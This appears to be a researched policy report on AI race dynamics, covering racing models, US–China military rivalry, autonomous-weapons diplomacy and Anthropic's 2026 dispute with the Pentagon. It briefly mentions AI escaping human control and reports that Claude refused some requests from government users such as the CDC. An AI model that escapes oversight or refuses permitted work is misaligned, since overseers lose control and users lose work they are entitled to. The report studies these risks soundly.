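The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule still cuts it to about 4%. The comparison between one-sided and shared restraint matters more than either forecast.

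Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one company acting alone. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, they find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a leader that shows restraint loses. The results differ largely because the models assume different amounts of luck in the race. A cautious company that still has some chance of winning puts less pressure on its rivals, so they may slow down. In Gan's model, however, rivals may speed up at first if the prize is small compared with what every lab keeps by surviving. A safety policy that a company can revise whenever it likes is also unlikely to convince rivals, because it is only a weak commitment.

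A shared rule must also cover the pace of development. On 29 September 2026, five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if every lab raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would respond by racing faster, undoing part of the benefit. If they made the same safety effort and also kept to a common pace, the risk would be about 4%.

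### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information can make a race more dangerous. They compare teams that know nobody's capabilities, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give average disaster risks of 0%, 33% and 42% respectively. A team that can see a rival just ahead knows that a small cut in safety may be enough to win, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take that risk. Teams that know nobody's capabilities are the safest in the model, though knowing everyone's can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and capability matters little.

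Later work has weakened this apparent defence of commercial secrecy. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, and adds a measure of how decisive a lead is. When the measure is low, at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning. At 20, the same lead gives it a 98% chance. The Armstrong model is the extreme case in which any lead guarantees victory.

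When states learn how far apart they are, they compete less if the gap is large and cut safety drastically if it is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect outweighs the second unless small leads are highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private. They point to the Manhattan Project, which the United States continued partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

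Hostility also changes the effect of a lead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivalry between states is moderate, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But when enmity is high, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that work, a larger gap brings more risk. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a larger lead always makes the leader safer. Whether one country or company can achieve safety by getting far ahead therefore depends on how its rival reacts. *The IAEA Solution*, which also models states, describes a possible bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, this works only for some sizes of gap.

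In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, but companies can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances steadily. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and its likelihood depends on how far the leading company is ahead of safety knowledge. Both companies race if the danger is low. If it is high, racing no longer serves their interests, and the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. A company that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

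Restraint also depends on trust in another model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where each of two companies suspects that its rival will never stop. Both race until disaster strikes if trust is low, but they almost always stop if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection of a rival's stopping can backfire, because each company is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

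Some heads of AI companies have said that they would slow down if their rivals did. If they mean it, they may need a regulator to inspect their rivals more than to enforce a slower pace. A regulator with confidential access could confirm that each company was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how close its rivals were. This would give companies the reassurance they lack in Fudenberg and Koh's model and avoid the temptation that Armstrong and colleagues describe. It would not work on companies that think the danger is small, since they would want to race even if they could see everything their rivals were doing.

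Gan concludes, more radically, that if every lab immediately published its findings about how to make AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. But the result suggests that commercial secrecy helps keep the race going, as well as hiding it from outsiders.

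### People and language models in a simulated race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Moniz Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model to study which habits spread when developers copy whoever is doing best. Acting safely lowers a developer's payoff in every round. Unsafe developers avoid that loss and move faster, but they alone bear the risk of a setback. The model therefore tests the effect of competitive pressure without a shared catastrophe.

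In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people recruited online play a similar game, each running a company. In every round, a safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units. Unsafe choices raised the winner's risk of losing everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% for someone who had never played safe. The main regression covered 338 participants.

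The results did not support the predictions the researchers had registered before collecting the data. People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The rules of the game may explain part of this. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, one unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. That move carries a risk of about 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group, a difference most people would hardly notice.

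The researchers added the 10% group later. It behaved differently from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about how. One caption describes less unsafe play at 10%, while the signs of the test results indicate more.

In the simpler versions of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe more than doubled after the opponent had done so. The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. Players who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe after a round in which both had played safe, but the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, being further behind was instead associated with a lower estimated chance of choosing unsafe again. These findings are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them, but they are consistent with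 the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads because people reciprocate it.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model mostly used a few patterns of play, whereas people showed all the patterns that the researchers identified. Only GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but unlike people's choices, its choices depended little on its opponent's last move.

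These figures do not show which models would run a laboratory most safely. When the researchers tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the game, it recalled the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. In another test, the choices changed when the researchers swapped the code letters that stood for safe and unsafe. Telling a model to play as someone with a large rather than a small appetite for risk raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies hand more decisions to AI agents, competitive pressure could affect those decisions through the instructions that the companies write.

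### How well the assumptions fit AI

Some safety work pays for itself, although Armstrong and colleagues treat every precaution as a loss of speed. Training models on human feedback, a method that safety researchers helped to develop, also made chatbots more useful and easier to sell. Companies will do such work without a rule requiring it. The race argument applies to precautions that cost more than they earn, such as delaying a release to run more tests. Even with these precautions, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources can reduce the danger when there are few competitors, because each company can afford more safety as well as more speed.

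The assumption of a single winner is harder to judge. So far AI has looked more like ordinary competition. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, which suggests that a lead is hard to keep. But Gan's model concerns a later period, when AI does much of the research itself. In the model, progress then accelerates so sharply that the second half of the capability scale takes only about three of the 18 months, so a lead of a few months could be worth far more than it is today.

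If a head start mattered half as much as Gan assumes, the risk of catastrophe in the race would be 49% instead of 75%. If it didn't matter at all, the risk would be 12%. People who believe the winner will take everything therefore have a reason to race that others lack, and by racing they may bring about the race they expect.

Policy could also reduce the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by every competitor to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If both teams in the worked example pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, and the risk falls from 80% to 60%. The difficulty is collecting the money, since a company that had won such a race might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

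The simplest models also leave out customers who punish carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) adds a chance that an unsafe developer is exposed and nobody adopts its product. With the payoffs in the experiment, a developer facing a safe rival earns 2.4 units a round by cutting corners, if it isn't exposed, and 1 by playing safe. Leaving aside the final prize, cutting corners earns less on average than playing safe once the chance of exposure is above about 58%. An insurer that charged careless companies more would also discourage cutting corners.

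Such penalties require someone to notice the carelessness, and secrecy makes that less likely. They also work better for some dangers than for others. A business customer can tell when a model keeps making mistakes and switch to another developer, but it is unlikely to know about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. It also cannot punish anyone after a catastrophe that destroys the whole market.

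## Military rivalry and exemptions for national security

A government could stop its own AI companies from racing each other by holding them all to the same rules, but it cannot impose those rules on companies in a rival country. If it expects AI to decide future wars, it may not want to slow its own companies. Military rivalry weakens AI governance because politicians and companies cite it as a reason not to regulate commercial developers, and because governments that do pass rules exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies.

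### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they respond in kind. All of them may end up less secure even though none wanted a war. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950, and in 1978 Robert Jervis identified two conditions that make it worse. The first is that defensive and offensive weapons look the same, so a state cannot show that its intentions are peaceful. The second is that attacking is easier than defending, so a state that waits may lose.

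AI comes close to meeting Jervis's condition that defensive capabilities resemble offensive ones. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in their own software can also find flaws in a foreign power grid. Armies and businesses use the same general-purpose models, so a company's commercial data centre adds to its country's military potential, and rivals may see it that way whatever the company intended.

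Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could help create new biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile missile launchers on which nuclear deterrence depends. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could keep the submarines and launchers hidden even from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. But unfounded fears of a first strike could make a government quicker to shoot in a crisis.

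States also find it hard to judge how strong their rivals are. They can count planes and missile silos by satellite, but they cannot easily count AI, and Rendall and colleagues add that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. One might not know that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

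An agreement to hold back would be hard to verify for similar reasons. The difference between a drone that waits for permission to fire and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that states have strategic reasons to hide which models they use in diplomacy, intelligence and security, and what they use them for. The companies that supply the models also have commercial and contractual reasons to say little. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 publications for work that evaluates AI for foreign policy and identified only 12 papers.

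Pozniak and Sania suggest giving evaluators edited technical documents, invented scenarios and secure places to test systems without seeing classified data. This could help a government check what it buys. It would be less useful for verifying a treaty, because a state could show inspectors one system and use another.

### Military systems and general AI leadership

Talk of an "AI race" between the United States and China mixes up two contests. In the military contest, armed forces want drones, targeting software and cyberweapons that work better than their opponents'. Many countries take part, including Russia, Israel and Ukraine, and an advantage may last only until an opponent copies the weapon or learns to jam it. The contest for general AI leadership is mainly between American and Chinese companies, which are trying to build a model that could do most intellectual work, including the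 research needed to build its successor.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict what armies do with AI without slowing any frontier developer. A limit on training large models would slow developers, but armies could still use the systems they already have. Military and commercial competition are still connected because armed forces buy commercial models, which led to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use. Politicians can therefore cite a military threat to argue against rules that would mostly affect civilian products.

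### The claim that regulation would hand victory to China

In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches capable humans at most intellectual tasks. President Trump said in 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The same year, supporters of a ten-year freeze on state AI laws said the United States would lose the AI race without it.

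As an argument against regulation, this depends on four premises:

1. Rules slow developers down.
2. Small delays decide who wins.
3. China would not accept similar limits.
4. Losing to China would be worse than the risks of racing.

Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts that AI raises serious security problems and asks whether deregulation would solve them.

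**Do rules slow developers down?** Abiri replies that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment, and notes that environmental standards did not kill the car industry. A review Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This is reassuring about average costs, but it is little evidence about the effects of a rule whose purpose is delay. A requirement to report accidents might cost a developer a few salaries, while a requirement to finish months of testing before training the next model would delay it by months. Opponents of regulation are therefore right that some rules slow developers down, but they weaken their case when they claim that all rules do.

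By Abiri's figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, giving up safety rules to extend it by a few weeks achieves little. The gap also closed while the United States had no general federal law restraining its developers, so regulation cannot have been the main reason. But the comparison ended in early 2025 and covered only public models, not those that companies or governments kept secret.

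Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best argument on the other side in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that a future superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could grow rather than shrink. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously but report doubts, because new ideas would still have to go through procurement and production, and spies could steal the advantage.

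Theft matters to both sides of the dispute because a rival that copies a model's weights gains as much ground in a day as a developer might lose during months of extra safety review. A rule requiring developers to guard their weights could therefore protect an American lead. Aschenbrenner also valued a lead partly because the United States could use some of that time to make AI safe, which is a reason to slow down at some point.

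The evidence is mixed on whether China would refuse similar limits, which is not among the three premises that Abiri sets out to test. China endorsed a declaration on military AI in 2023 but declined to endorse its successors. It regulates its own companies, but those rules don't commit it to anything with other countries, and outsiders cannot check how it applies them to secret work. American refusals to negotiate make the question harder to answer, because nobody learns what China would have accepted.

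Abiri argues that deregulating AI makes a country less secure even if it stays ahead. In the near term, deregulation leaves more openings for cyberattacks and disinformation. Later it lets more people acquire the means to make biological weapons, and eventually it leads to AI that nobody can control. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that a state that wins the race to superintelligence may end up with less power than the AI. Aschenbrenner would reply that losing the race is worse, because an authoritarian state with superintelligence could dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently.

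The premises can be combined in a simple calculation. Suppose a rule raises the chance that China wins by *p* and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *r*. If a Chinese victory would do harm *L* and a catastrophe harm *D*, the rule does more harm than good only if:

p × L > r × D

Suppose a rule raises the chance of a Chinese victory by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2. The rule would be a mistake only if a Chinese victory were more than 40% as bad as the catastrophe. The increase in the chance of a Chinese victory is smaller if the rule burdens developers little or if leads in AI are short-lived. The reduction in the chance of catastrophe is smaller if China refuses to adopt a similar rule, because a Chinese developer could still cause the catastrophe. The argument about competition with China is therefore most persuasive against a long pause that binds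 only American companies. It is weak against security requirements, accident reporting or tests that developers can run without much delay.

The rapid spread of AI, which Abiri emphasizes, is also a problem for supporters of regulation. If Chinese companies can catch up within months, domestic rules alone cannot provide much of the security Abiri hopes for.

### China's rules and China's aims

China has regulated public-facing AI earlier and more closely than the US federal government has. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public must follow the state's rules on content. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated material. The 2023 measures do not cover systems,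 however powerful, that companies develop or use without offering them to the public.

These rules disprove the claim that Chinese developers operate without constraint. But many of the rules protect the Communist Party's control over information, and avoiding forbidden political topics does not make a chatbot safer in a laboratory. China's published AI safety framework discusses the danger of losing control of AI, but it is guidance, and companies face no penalties for ignoring it.

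Whether China is in the same race is a separate dispute. Rendall and colleagues conclude that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 gives this view some support, because it concentrates on getting AI into factories, hospitals and public services. But China announced in 2017 that it meant to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the heads of Alibaba and DeepSeek have said they are aiming for artificial general intelligence or something beyond it.

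A company's ambition is not a national programme, though a government can adopt it later. China's emphasis on practical uses may also have more to do with a shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls have worsened, than with a lack of interest in superintelligence. The evidence supports the cautious view that China is "not yet" sprinting towards superintelligence better than it supports a confident claim either way. In a security dilemma, American officials who treat a Chinese sprint as certain may help to provoke it.

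### How exemptions write rivalry into law

A national-security exemption excludes military, defence or intelligence uses from a law or treaty. Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to private contractors as well as armies and intelligence agencies.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A system sold for both civilian and military use must meet the Act's requirements, and so must a military system that a ministry later uses for ordinary policing. The Act still doesn't cover the ministry's military use of these systems, or a system that a contractor builds only for military use. Secrecy makes this boundary hard to enforce, since a regulator may never hear about a system that a ministry has classified as military.

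Rivalry is one reason for this clause. Another is that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, which limits the Union's authority. For military systems, the Act's preamble adds that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force. Governments have so far failed to agree on any binding international rules specific to autonomous weapons.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has two exemptions. It excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely. For activities that protect national security interests, it says a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention, on the understanding that the state still obeys international law, including human rights law, and respects its democratic institutions. That condition preserves obligations the state already had, but it doesn't give an outside body the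 power to decide whether a surveillance programme really concerns national security.

Both texts therefore leave the bodies with the strongest reasons for secrecy under the supervision of their own governments. A national parliament or court may still restrain these bodies, but campaigners can make little use of the AI Act or the convention against a classified system.

### The REAIM summits

Governments have discussed military AI separately at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits in The Hague in 2023, with companies and researchers also attending. The United States and China both endorsed the resulting Call to Action, which predicted that AI would "drastically impact the future of military operations" (quoted in Natorski).

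About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more practical document at the second summit in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China both declined.

None of these documents was binding. The loss of support is discouraging because the two leading AI powers would not sign even a text they could have ignored without legal consequences. Their refusal also suggests that they thought the declaration might matter politically, since governments seldom bother to reject statements they think will have no effect.

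### Votes at the United Nations

Most countries support some kind of international rules on military AI. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed three resolutions on the subject by large majorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Countries against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
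| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

China abstained on autonomous weapons and did not oppose the other two. The most important change was in the US position. The United States was in the majority when a General Assembly committee voted on autonomous weapons in November 2024, but a year later it voted with Russia. The 2024 count was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.

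General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. A vote of 164 to 6 shows that few states are opposed, but it cannot stop those six from building the weapons.

### The autonomous-weapons talks

Talks that could produce binding rules on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In these talks, autonomous weapons are those that can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

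In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft good enough to begin negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

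The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) describes what happened to the proposal in detail, and with evident sympathy for the majority, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which meant they had not agreed on the wording.

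On Friday night the treaty's supporters made a series of concessions. They replaced "protocol" with an "instrument" that would contain binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning they were still asking to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both had been removed. The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

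The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the text, and the members will then decide whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had argued for voluntary norms, while Russia said the laws of war already cover the technology. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

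The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST. Worldwide, the group counts 130 supporters against about a dozen opponents, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Supporters far outnumber opponents on either count, but under the consensus rule they cannot override an objection.

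A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reasonably took some comfort that a protocol remains possible and that the deadline is two years away, which is short for arms diplomacy. But Russia and the United States can use the same veto in 2028. The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s, though it would bind only the countries that joined.

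### The shared interest in avoiding accidents

Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from a nuclear war started by a software error or from an AI that escaped everyone's control, so they share an interest in preventing both. Whether they can act on that interest depends on what each would gain by cheating on an agreement.

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing while its rival holds back at 3, a race by both sides at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 1. It does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections, hotlines and regular talks could raise that estimate. If the government instead values racing alone at 5, it will race whatever it expects its rival to do.

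People who believe that the winner could safely dominate the world have reason to choose the higher figure, while those who think the winner might lose control of its own AI should choose a lower one. A government that becomes convinced of this danger has less reason to cheat, so evidence about it can affect diplomacy as well as engineering.

Nuclear command is the clearest example of agreement. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar pledge two years earlier. Yet all three voted against a 2025 UN resolution demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems. Their votes showed that they preferred promises they had worded themselves, not necessarily that they wanted machines to launch missiles.

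The promise by Biden and Xi includes no inspections and covers only the final decision. A president could keep it while relying on AI to identify an attack and recommend a response within minutes. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders may trust such advice too much in a crisis. They also note that the Soviet Union built a system known as "dead hand" to automate part of a nuclear launch, and that a weaker power afraid of losing its deterrent might be tempted to do the same.

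Broader talks between the two governments have produced less. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve AI safety both on its own and in cooperation with China. Some measures make sense without an agreement. For example, a country that keeps AI away from its own launch systems is less likely to start a war by mistake, even if its rival does nothing. Governments need each other's consent mainly for limits that would make them give up an advantage, such as slowing development or banning a useful weapon, and military rivalry makes these limits the hardest to obtain.

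## What happened when a company refused military terms

Armed forces buy AI from commercial developers, so a developer might be able to restrain them by refusing to sell for certain uses. Anthropic tried this in 2026, when it barred the US military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers and declared Anthropic a risk to national security. A few months later, the government began deciding when Anthropic and OpenAI could release new models to the public.

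### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military customers looser rules than everyone else, letting them use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or switch it off.

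In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons alone. On surveillance, he said that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials in January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods, to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. Lin observed that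 the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations and had just described Anthropic in a memo as hostile, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

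### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal hours after the break with Anthropic. According to Lin's order, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. Amodei was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his memo is weak evidence about what OpenAI agreed to.

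Hegseth's January instruction is a better guide. If officials followed it, every developer that signed a new contract accepted "any lawful use", whatever technical safeguards it also negotiated. Under that clause, existing law sets the limits on military AI. A developer that thinks the law is out of date cannot use its contract to hold the Pentagon to a higher standard.

Willing rivals also weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. In the Armstrong model of an AI race, a rule that binds only the leading developer can let a less careful competitor win. Anthropic's refusal similarly changed who supplied the Pentagon but did not stop it from seeking AI without those restrictions.

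### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress wrote two laws on supply-chain risk. An ordinary federal court can hear challenges under the older one, section 3252. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Judge Lin, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
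|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest form of interference | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Main reason the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice given to Anthropic | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Congress passed section 3252 out of concern about attacks on military computer systems, and the Pentagon's early instructions for applying it referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. The 2018 Act is worded more broadly, and the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Act covers Claude.

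CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that much depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

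Suppose a software company sells the army a mapping program on the condition that nobody uses it to choose targets, and builds the program to reject such requests. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably call the company a supply-chain risk even though it had disclosed the condition before the sale. On Henderson's reading, it could do so only if the company had hidden the restriction or meant to do harm. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements describe different threats.

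Different laws explain only part of the disagreement, because both courts also applied the same Constitution. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions. The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion even if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for about two years, and nobody there had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. Michael's memo also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the government's explanation that it acted because Anthropic would not agree to a term the government considered essential.

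The courts also viewed the technical risk differently. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. The D.C. Circuit focused on what Anthropic does before delivery, when it trains Claude to follow a set of written principles. Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

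That second concern is more serious than the alleged back door, since a buyer cannot determine a model's principles by inspecting its weights. But the known failures seem minor in Lin's account. In the main example, from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new model before approving it. Unpredictability is not unique to Anthropic's models, either. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during the oral argument. That description would apply equally to the models that replaced Claude.

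Both courts may be partly right about motive, because a buyer can have a sound reason to drop a supplier and also want to punish it. The breadth of the February orders suggests punishment. In her preliminary ruling in March, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin noted that Trump's ban would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, which fear of a weapon failing in battle could not explain. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure, Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, for which the military explanation is more plausible.

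### Who should decide how armies use AI?

The government's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how a country fights, because voters can remove a president but not a company's board. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, accepted in an institute statement that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he argued that it cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

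This argument holds whether or not Anthropic's limits were wise. Another company might refuse to let its model help defend an ally in order to protect its sales to the attacker. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called to ask for permission in real time. A commander under attack could hardly wait for that permission. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority called the danger of a model failing in the middle of an operation "deeply sobering".

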